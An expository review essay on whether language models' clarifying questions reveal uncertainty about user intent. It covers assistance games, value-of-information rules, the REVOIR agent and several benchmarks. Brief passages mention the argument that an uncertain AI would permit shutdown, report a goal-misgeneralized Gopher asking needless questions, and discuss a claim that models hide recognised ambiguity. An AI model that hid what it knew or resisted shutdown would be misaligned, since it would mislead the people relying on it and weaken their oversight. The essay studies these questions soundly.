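# Clarifying questions from language models as evidence of uncertainty about what users want

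## What is inferred from a question, and what else could explain it

Language models are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to respond to requests. A user's request often fits more than one purpose. The model can then pick a reading and answer, or it can ask a clarifying question, whose answer should settle what the user is asking for. This choice matters to research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because one influential proposal in the field is to build machines that start out unsure what people want and act on that uncertainty. A model that asks what its user means looks like such a machine, but whether it is one depends on what else could have produced the question.

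*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example in which a user had a company's table of deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019 and asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (A carryforward is a past loss that a company can set against later taxable profit.) The user meant the figure at December 31, 2019, which was 73,260. A standard model answered at once and wrongly combined the two years. A model prompted to clarify asked for more context, and the user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward. The model then answered 131,028, which was also wrong. A model that Li and colleagues had trained to clarify asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the right number. The user was simulated by a second language model that knew the true intent.

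An intent is what the user wants from a request, which the user knows but the model cannot see. A request is underspecified when it fits more than one intent and those intents call for different responses. If the company had reported the same amount in both years, the user could still have meant either year, but the model would not have needed to ask which.

A belief, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over the possible intents, and entropy measures how spread out it is. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If 2018 and 2019 are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If 2019 has a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.47 bits, and if one year is certain, it is zero. Information gain is how much an answer reduces entropy. For an agent that started with even odds, the reply "as of December 31, 2019" provides 1 bit. The reply to the vague question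 provides none, since a user who meant 2018 would have said the same. Entropy also counts differences between intents that don't affect the result, so decision theorists use a separate quantity, the value of information, to measure how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome.

A model's not asking a question is poor evidence that it is certain what the user wants, because its training may discourage questions. Models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conversations people compare in RLHF differ only in the last message. People therefore compare a clarifying question with a finished answer without seeing what the question would have led to. A model trained this way might guess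 no matter how unsure it is.

A model's ask rate is the share of requests it answers with a clarifying question. Its selectivity is the ask rate on ambiguous requests minus the ask rate on clear ones. Li and colleagues tried several prompts with one small model on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. When the prompt required a question every time, the ask rate was 100% on both kinds of request, so selectivity was zero. When the prompt let the model choose, the ask rate was 32.9% on ambiguous requests and 41.0% on clear ones, a selectivity of about −8 points. A high ask rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of uncertainty about what users want. Positive selectivity shows that the questions correlate with some feature of the requests, but which feature is disputed.

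### The assistance game

The standard version of the proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot who share one reward. The reward for each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that fixes what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot needs no separate bonus for learning, because its reward depends on θ and anything that reveals θ can improve its later actions. It can learn about θ by watching the human or by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current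 state and the robot's belief about θ, so a question is an ordinary move, valuable for how the answer changes that belief. The argument that such a machine would let people switch it off relies on the same uncertainty.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to conversation. Its assistant, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about the user's intent, and anyone can read the weights to see whether it is uncertain. REVOIR simulates the answers a question might receive and asks only if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

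The model in the carryforward case provides no such list. Li and colleagues state that it responds to the conversation so far and maintains no explicit belief about the intent. Training may still have produced some internal equivalent of a belief, but an observer has to infer that from the model's behaviour or look inside the network.

### The inference and its gap

Reasoning back from behaviour usually goes like this:

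1. An agent that is uncertain about a user's intent asks a clarifying question when asking is worthwhile.
2. This model asks a clarifying question.
3. So this model is uncertain about the user's intent.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and neuroscientists know it well because they are often tempted to infer a mental state from a brain signal. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives the example of a brain region that becomes active when a person feels fear. If the sound of a child laughing also activates the region, then activity there doesn't establish that the person is afraid, even though fear does activate it.

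The inference from a question to uncertainty would be valid if only uncertain agents asked questions. That is true of REVOIR, apart from estimation errors. If it put all the weight on one intent, no answer could improve its action, so any penalty for asking would make it act instead. It is not true of language models in general. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknown variables, asking the user for each value before giving the result. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe this as the behaviour of a system whose goal is to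 query the user at least once before answering. Gopher is an old model and the task is simple, but this one case is enough to show that an agent can ask without being uncertain.

What survives is a weaker and more useful claim about probabilities. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* treats the brain-imaging version of the problem with Bayes' theorem, and the same step works for questions. Let U be the hypothesis that a model's asking comes from uncertainty about intent, and C some rival hypothesis. Then

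P(U | question) / P(C | question) = P(question | U) / P(question | C) × P(U) / P(C).

The middle term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the question is under one hypothesis than under the other. It is all that the question contributes. If the question is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The last term, the prior odds, comes from other information, such as how developers trained the model.

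### What else could produce the question

The inference requires uncertainty-driven asking, in which an internal state of the network represents several intents as possible and causes the question. The uncertainty must be about the intent, because a model that cannot find the carryforward in the table may ask for help without doubting what the user wants.

In cue-driven asking, the wording, topic or format of a request triggers a question because those features accompanied rewarded questions in training. A model that has seen thousands of financial tables may have learned to ask "Which period?" when a user requests an amount without giving a year. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, reports a pattern that fits this explanation. One group of its questions is ambiguous about recognition policy, roughly the accounting rule for when an item counts. Models almost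 never ask about that policy and typically ask about the period or the entity instead. A stock question triggered by the topic would produce this pattern, but so would genuine uncertainty in a model that was unsure of the period and didn't know that the recognition rule mattered.

A model that has learned to recognise what human annotators call ambiguous, and asks when a request falls in that class, is harder to distinguish from one that asks because it is uncertain what the user wants. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with large language models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 by imitation on 611 vague questions paired with clarifying questions and 12,311 clear questions paired with direct answers. The resulting model failed to ask on 44.6% of vague questions and asked needlessly on 1.2% of clear ones. They then trained another copy with only 611 direct answers,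 so that asking and answering were equally common, and the two error rates became 7.1% and 12.2%, although the test questions were no clearer or vaguer than before. A classifier's threshold shifts in the same way when the mix of labels changes. A model that asks out of uncertainty might also change this way if it learned from the mix how readily to ask, so the result does not rule out uncertainty. But it shows that how often a model asks depends partly on the proportions of its training set. The model that asked about the period in the carryforward case was trained in a similar way, with a reward for asking on items that annotators had marked as ambiguous.

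A question that annotators label ambiguous may not leave a model uncertain. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, which covers all of a question's valid answers, from model ambiguity, which covers only the answers that a given model knows. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. An annotator who knows both films marks the question as ambiguous. A model that has come across only the later film has just one reading of the question, so if it asks "Which film?", a learned detector of ambiguous questions is a better explanation than uncertainty. The distinction is based on answers, so it needs adjusting before it applies to intent. A model could know that there are two films but know the cast of only one. It would then have reason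 to doubt which film the user meant, even though it could offer only one answer.

The last alternative explanation is that the model asks because its instructions tell it to, as they do in many experiments. In the work of Li and colleagues, the system prompt (the standing text that precedes each request) lists clarifying among the available actions and directs the model to clarify "if ambiguous". A model might respond to that line by asking an occasional question, with little regard to which requests need one. *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a 2026 benchmark of reasoning about preferences, checks for this by comparing two wordings that leave the same options open. One neutrally instructs the model to choose the logically appropriate next step, and the other reminds it that it can ask for missing preferences. If the model asks more often with the reminder, the reminder caused the extra questions, since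 the requests are identical. Those questions could still fall on the right requests, so selectivity has to be measured under both wordings.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An instruction may set how readily a model asks clarifying questions while the model's uncertainty determines when it asks them, and a detector trained on labels might rely on how much the network's own candidate answers vary.

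### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a tester is equally likely to be facing an uncertainty-driven model or a cue-driven one, whose cue is a request for an amount that names no year. Both models ask a clarifying question on 80% of ambiguous requests. The tester asks the carryforward question about a table with two years, and the model asks which year. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, so the odds are still even, and they would stay even after a thousand such questions.

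The tester then pairs the same sentence with a table that has figures only for 2019, which removes the ambiguity but keeps the cue. Suppose the uncertainty-driven model asks a clarifying question on 5% of such requests and the cue-driven model on 75%.

| Request | Response | Uncertainty-driven | Cue-driven | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Clear, carries the cue | Asks | 5% | 75% | 15 for cue-driven |
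| Clear, carries the cue | Answers | 95% | 25% | 3.8 for uncertainty-driven |

If a model asks a clarifying question about a clear request, the probability that it asks because it is uncertain falls from 50% to about 6%. If it answers directly instead, that probability rises from 50% to about 79%, and three direct answers in a row raise it to about 98% if each is independent of the others. Clear requests are the informative test items, but a test of whether models ask often enough would leave them out.

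The calculation compares only the two hypotheses it was given. A model might ask for clarification whenever it sees a more specific cue, such as an amount without a year above a table with several years. It would answer directly whenever the table had one year, so its questions would seem to come from uncertainty. A tester could detect the cue by trying another kind of ambiguity, such as a figure that might refer to the whole company or to one segment. As the cue becomes more elaborate, it gets closer to a detector of ambiguity, and the tester can no longer tell the two apart from behaviour on familiar kinds of request.

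### Tests that can separate the explanations

Researchers have studied this problem for two decades in apes and monkeys that look for missing information or decline hard trials. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews many of these experiments, including the tubes task. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and apes look inside more often when they have not seen which one. The apes might be responding to learned cues, or an ape with no answer ready might look simply because no other response competes with looking. Experimenters have therefore tested whether such behaviour carries over to new tasks and whether it changes when it requires more effort. When looking took more effort, apes cut back sharply on needless looking but kept looking when they lacked the information. Some critics still object that an animal can be uncertain without knowing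 that it is. That objection has less force for clarifying questions, because uncertainty-driven asking requires only that the model be uncertain and that this uncertainty cause the question.

One kind of test measures a language model's uncertainty separately from whether it asks questions. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave three models that handle both images and text a description and three coloured grids, and had them pick the grid that the speaker meant. They sampled every answer five times and took the share that agreed as the model's confidence. The speaker's intent in this game is the choice of grid, so disagreement among the samples is a rough measure of uncertainty about intent. In a separate run, they told the models to ask when uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder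 ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, asked on 23% to 26% of items at every difficulty level, although its accuracy without the option of asking fell from 86% on the easiest items to 68% on the hardest. Obedience to the instruction fits this flat rate better than uncertainty does. GPT-5-mini's pattern is what uncertainty would produce, but the model could also have been using the visible similarity of the colours as a cue to ask.

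Changing the request can separate the cue from the ambiguity, as in the example of the table with one year. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to planning tasks by pairing facts of identical form. In one pair, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. A model that relies only on form has no reason to ask about one vehicle more than the other.

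Another test is how the model responds to the answer. An agent that asked because it was unsure which of two years the user meant should give one figure on hearing "2019" and another on hearing "2018". In the grid game, one of the researchers replied to all 116 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked, and accuracy on those items fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. Only 42% of the questions were relevant to the task, and for the rest the researcher reworded the description instead. A failure like this is evidence against the model having asked out of uncertainty, unless it was unable to use what it learned. Success is weaker evidence for uncertainty, because a model can answer correctly after a reply that tells it nothing. Gopher, for example, asked "What's 6?", was told "6", and then gave the correct answer, 8.

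## When asking is the best choice

An assistant can be unsure what a user wants and still do best by acting at once, because a question takes up the user's time and the answer may not change what the assistant does. Decision theorists have had a rule for this choice since the 1960s, which is to ask if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. Observers can use this rule to predict whether a genuinely uncertain agent would ask about a given request, then compare that prediction with what a model does.

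Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to intent θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a to a user who has that intent. An agent that acts now picks the action with the best average, which is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If it asks question q instead, it hears some answer y and revises its belief from b to b_y. The value of information (VoI) of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

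*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to guide language models. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each candidate question and asks the question with the highest remainder. If no remainder is above zero, it acts instead of asking.

If the agent's probabilities are right, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. The value is zero when every possible answer leads to the same action, so a question is worthless to an agent that cannot adapt to the reply, however uncertain the agent is.

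### The rule in numbers

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The right response is worth 1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Acting immediately on the more likely reading is worth 0.7 on average. Asking always leads to the right response and is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, acting immediately is worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the agent should act, although it will misread one user in twenty.

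Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. If the right response is worth 10 and the penalty for asking is still 0.1, then at 95% confidence acting is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9. A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever confidence is below 90%, ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues had an agent guess animals, where a correct guess was worth 1, and diagnose diseases, where it was worth 10, with the same penalty per question. In the medical task, their agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold had stopped.

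If the probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, but the user can correct a wrong first attempt with a loss of 0.2, acting is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3, an expected value of 0.94. That is more than the 0.9 from asking, even though the agent is as uncertain as before. With two readings and these losses, asking never beats acting. Even at 50–50, the expected loss from correction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as the loss from asking a question. An agent with a full bit of uncertainty could therefore handle every such request without asking, so the lack of a question would not show that it was certain.

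This result depends on how often the user corrects misreadings. If the user notices a misreading only half the time, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.82, and asking is better again. But if the user is distracted and answers the question correctly only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the same as acting without corrections.

| Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Circumstances | Acting | Asking | Better choice |
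|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | First attempt is final | 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | User corrects every error, cost 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Act |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | User corrects half of errors, cost 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | First attempt is final, 80% of answers right | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.29 | First attempt is final | 0.95 | 0.90 | Act |
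| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.29 | First attempt is final, reward 10 | 9.50 | 9.90 | Ask |

People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies in imagined scenes. In one, a customer asks what drinks there are, and the bartender can list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wants. When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if they had no idea which kind the customer wanted than if they had a strong hint. When there were four, the hint made no credible difference to how often they asked, but participants without it listed all four more often. Besides asking or guessing, then, a bartender can give an answer that covers every reading of the question, and one who does so may be just as unsure as one who asks.

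In a second experiment, participants received instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet. Ratings were about 20 points higher when there was some doubt than when there was none, but more doubt did not raise them further. They were about 4 points higher when a mistake would have serious consequences. So even in people, whose uncertainty is not in dispute, how likely they are to ask is a poor measure of how much doubt they have.

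### Information gain is a different criterion

Many systems choose their questions by expected information gain, the average drop in entropy that an answer brings:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y P(y | q) H(b_y).

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Uncertainty of Thoughts* that when a yes-or-no question has a reliable answer, the expected information gain from asking it equals the entropy of the answer, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. By this measure, the best question is one where yes and no are equally likely. For example, if three possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, asking whether the third is true gains 1 bit, while asking about the first gains only 0.72 bits.

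The formula doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose again that the company reported the same loss carryforward for 2018 and 2019, and that the user is equally likely to mean either year. Asking "Which year?" gains one bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can gain. Its value of information is zero, because the agent will give the same figure either way, and the penalty of 0.1 for asking leaves the user worse off. Suppose also that the user means the whole company with probability 0.9 and a subsidiary, which has a different figure, with probability 0.1. Asking which one the user means gains only 0.47 bits, but it raises the expected result from 0.9 to 1. An agent that maximises information gain would ask about the year, while one that uses the value of information would prefer the question about the subsidiary.

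The same thing happens in less artificial cases. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The user hasn't specified the food or the table's wood, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that if an agent's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true intent, its expected reward is minus the entropy of its belief, and the value of a question equals its expected information gain. Information gain is therefore the right criterion for an agent whose only purpose is to be confident in the right intent.

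Information gain remains popular because it requires no estimate of how good each response would be. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for open-ended questions, still picks the candidate question that most reduces the entropy of the possible answers, and some developers use information gain as a training reward. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), an agent playing a version of Battleship chooses its question by information gain, but uses a second criterion, the chance of hitting a ship, to decide whether to ask it or shoot. The agent compares that chance after an answer with the chance now.

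### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that plays what they call a conversational assistance game. The game's state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. The shared reward is a score for how well the outcome serves the user's intent, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and receive wrong responses. In one version, the assistant's first response ends the conversation, while in the other, the user can accept or correct it.

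Nobody can solve such a game exactly when intents and messages can be any piece of text, so REVOIR approximates. For ambiguous questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user meant. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each one fits the conversation, and the ratings, scaled to add up to 1, are the belief.
2. The model drafts a response in light of that belief and rates the draft against each hypothesis. The weighted average of these ratings is the estimated value of acting.
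3. The model proposes five questions. For every pairing of a question with a hypothesis, it plays a user who has that intent and writes the answer such a user would give. REVOIR then updates the belief, drafts a new response and rates it as before. The average over hypotheses is the estimated value of asking that question.
4. REVOIR subtracts the costs and asks the best question if its value is higher than that of acting. Otherwise it sends its response.

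If the user can make corrections, the value of acting also includes what a correction would add. REVOIR simulates a correction for each hypothesis and sets the probability of receiving one to 1 minus the largest weight in its belief. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that probability is 0.3, and the calculation gives the figure of 0.94 in the numerical example.

### Ambiguous questions and user corrections

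The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of conditions that specify what the asker might have meant. A language model given the true condition played the user, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had little room for improvement. It scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it was given the reference answer first.

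When the first response was final, REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions under its tightest limit on message length, and 0.553 with 5.6 questions under its loosest. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version that used the same kind of belief and the same prompts, but whose criterion was information gain instead of answer quality. It asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. Since the two versions differ only in their criterion, this is good evidence that asking questions to reduce uncertainty leads to questions that have little effect on the answer.

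REVOIR's advantage over ordinary prompting is less clear with this model. ReAct, a common method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. Drawing twenty ReAct samples at each step and taking a vote scored 0.564, higher than any setting of REVOIR, though it took more than three times as much text processing. But REVOIR beat every variant of ReAct on correctness with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini.

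When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B asked fewer questions under every limit. The average fell from 1.9 to 1.0 under the tightest limit and from 5.6 to 2.6 under the loosest. The total number of questions and corrections also fell under every limit except the tightest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The user's requests were no clearer, and REVOIR formed its belief in the same way. It asked fewer questions because acting had become less risky, as in the numerical example.

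ReAct went the other way with the same model, from 3.8 questions to 4.5, even though its instructions pointed out that it could now commit to an answer sooner. We would not expect this from an agent that was weighing questions against corrections. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when corrections were possible, under every method except the one based on information gain. For ReAct, this drop is consistent with sensibly weighing questions against corrections, but equally consistent with simply following its instructions.

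Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.4-mini did under ReAct. Above the low setting, the model rarely asked for clarification, and its correctness improved only slightly and irregularly. They suggest that it uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. This might also have made the model more confident about what users meant. More reasoning could have shown which reading was most likely, but not which one a particular simulated user had in mind, because the request alone does not determine that.

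A model can also avoid asking by answering several readings of a question at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four versions between 1947 and 1994. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than all of the interactive methods, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. Like the bartender who lists all the drinks, a model that does this may be acting on its doubt without asking anything. If a model asks fewer questions as its reasoning increases, that is therefore weak evidence that it has become more certain.

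### Household preferences

The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a text simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and is scored on the share of those preferences it satisfies. REVOIR, running on Llama-3.1-70B with other users' preference profiles as examples, satisfied 56.0% of preferences after about two questions. It satisfied 58.8% when the examples included the user's own profile. A policy that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 43% to 44% after almost ten questions.

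REVOIR's lead over the fine-tuned policy comes partly from the example profiles, not only from good questions. Without the profiles, REVOIR still asked roughly two questions, but its score fell to between 49.5% and 51.5%, which erased about half of the lead. An assistant that always asked put about 22 questions to each user and satisfied only 51% to 52% of preferences.

How REVOIR represented its belief mattered even more. These scores come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version, with the same decision rule and language model, assigns weights to six complete profiles. Without examples, it satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. An agent can therefore follow the right rule and still ask poor questions because its belief is poor.

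Dong and colleagues found a similar problem. With Gemini-2.5-Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, their agent beat the best tuned alternative when the penalty per question was between 0.01 and 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not lose this much on average, because it could always act without asking. The agent probably overestimated what it would learn, and its stated probabilities were indeed less accurate for diseases than for animals.

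### Simulated users and short foresight

Language models simulated the users in all of the REVOIR tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked one simulator by asking people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. Some of those answers seemed fine but conflicted with the asker's intended meaning. Real users may therefore let some misreadings pass that the simulator corrected, which would make acting first less effective because it depends on users correcting mistakes. In the numerical example, acting beats asking only if the user catches more than five out of six errors.

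Late corrections can also waste far more work than early ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in long tasks, information about the goal is useful only during roughly the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs can help until about the halfway point. Wasted computation grows steadily with delay. A fixed correction penalty of 0.2 might suit a wrong answer in a chat but would be much too low for an agent that has spent hours on the wrong project.

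REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that a question can be worth asking because its answer makes a later question useful. Suppose there are four equally likely readings. A response that covers all four scores 0.6, one that fits the right reading scores 1, and one that fits a wrong reading scores 0. Each question halves the number of readings and lowers the score by 0.1. After one question, a guess between the remaining two readings scores 0.5 on average, even before the deduction, so the agent would still give the general response and the first question seems worthless. After two questions, the agent knows the intent and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that looks one step ahead never asks the first question, despite having two bits of uncertainty, and settles for 0.6. Hu and colleagues do simulate several turns ahead, but they add up the information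 gained at each turn instead of estimating how much the final result improves.

### Beliefs around a model and beliefs inside it

REVOIR and the Battleship agent both represent their beliefs explicitly. The Battleship agent, for example, keeps a weighted sample of the boards that are still possible. Researchers wrote the procedure that turns these beliefs into questions, so they know that uncertainty causes the system to ask. They know this about the whole system, but not about the language model inside it. GPT-5.4-mini can produce weighted readings of a request when REVOIR prompts it to, but it asks for clarification very little under ReAct. This shows that the model has the knowledge to list and rate readings, but not whether it represents several readings when it simply receives a request.

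Other researchers have trained a model to choose the question itself. In *CLARINET*, Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024) worked on finding books that users only vaguely remember. They generated many candidate questions, simulated the answers, and kept the questions that moved the right book well up the ranking. They then trained a small language model to write such questions directly. It found the right book 17% more often, in relative terms, than a system that compared candidate questions by information gain during the conversation. The model still relied partly on an outside estimate of which book the user wanted, since its input included the search system's probabilities for the top few books.

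Pranav M R and colleagues also removed that support. They hid details from full descriptions of images and rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for recovering them through questions. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The researchers call the assistant's final image description a best response to its implicit estimate of what the user values. But the training does not require such an estimate. Cue-driven questions about the kinds of detail most often missing in training could also earn the reward, and they would help real people too.

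## How often models ask rather than guess

In *CLAM* (2022), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar showed that a prompt can get a language model to choose between answering an ambiguous question and asking a follow-up. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that without such prompting, models of that time tended to pick one interpretation and answer it, and asked for clarification less often than people did. More recent results vary widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) asked for clarification on about 0.3% of ambiguous questions in one test and averaged 1.2 clarifying turns per request in another.

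### Recognising ambiguity without asking

The lower figure comes from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked the questions that have more than one reading. Of these, 425 were clear and 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to films from 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered every question, once with Wikipedia passages about the topic and once without. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether each response contained a clarifying question. In a separate run, Su and Cardie gave the ten models a definition of ambiguity and told them to label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous.

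The table gives the results without passages, as percentages of the questions of each kind.

| Model | Asks: ambiguous | Asks: clear | Says "ambiguous": ambiguous | Says "ambiguous": clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.7 | 0.2 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 0.0 | 80.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
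| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.2 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.2 | 54.8 | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.9 | 5.4 | 68.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9 | 2.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 | 63.3 |

(The paper's text calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

No model asked for clarification on more than 5.4% of either the ambiguous or the clear questions. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked slightly more often when the question was clear, so their selectivity was negative. Claude Sonnet had the highest selectivity, about 2 percentage points, but that figure is based on about 13 questions.

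With rates this low, the judge's mistakes matter. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, yet it classed only 91.7% as plain answers. Given its definitions and the other figures, it should have classed at least 99% that way. Even if every response not classed as a plain answer had contained a question, GPT-4.1 would still have guessed more than 90% of the time.

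The labelling run suggests that most guesses, at least by the stronger models, were not due to a failure to notice that a question had several readings. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled three quarters of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but it asked for clarification on almost none of them when its task was to answer. The instruction to answer may have discouraged questions, so we can't infer from this result how often GPT-4.1 would ask in an open conversation.

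Su and Cardie go further and conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but hide it. The last column of the table weakens that claim. GPT-4.1 also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will label most of the ambiguous ones correctly even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. Of the questions GPT-4.1 called ambiguous, 66% were ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of the whole sample. For Qwen2.5-14B the figure was 58%, so its verdicts carried almost no information.

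Annotators may have missed a second reading in some of the questions they marked as clear, but this is unlikely to explain most of these false alarms. Su and Cardie also tested versions of the ambiguous questions that had been rewritten to leave only one reading, and GPT-4.1 called 52% of them ambiguous, about the same as for the clear questions. The prompt's definition of ambiguity may have encouraged the false alarms, because it includes any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any short question.

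Adding the Wikipedia passages did not raise any model's ask rate, and it lowered most of them. Claude Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without reasoning about whether it still has several readings. This explanation fits the ask rates better than it fits the labels. With passages, GPT-4o called 62.4% of ambiguous questions and 35.8% of clear questions ambiguous, so the gap between the two grew from about 18 points to 27. It grew for nine of the ten models. Most models therefore got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones while asking no more often. This is stronger evidence than the raw labels that a model can recognize ambiguity without asking about it. However, an uncertain agent might also ask less if the passages made one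 reading look much more likely than the rest.

### Requests that lack something essential

The AmbigQA questions usually have an answer that will satisfy many of the people who ask them, but models behave differently when a request gives them almost no basis for an answer. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 500 requests for advice that each leave out something crucial. In one, a traveller who has booked a downtown hotel and has $100 a day to spend asks where to find authentic local food but doesn't name the city. OpenAI's o3 scored each response from 0 to 10, taking off points for faults such as asking about something other than the most important missing fact. The averages, expressed as percentages, therefore measure how well a model asks, not how often. Because every request lacks something, they also can't show whether a model asks only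 when it needs to.

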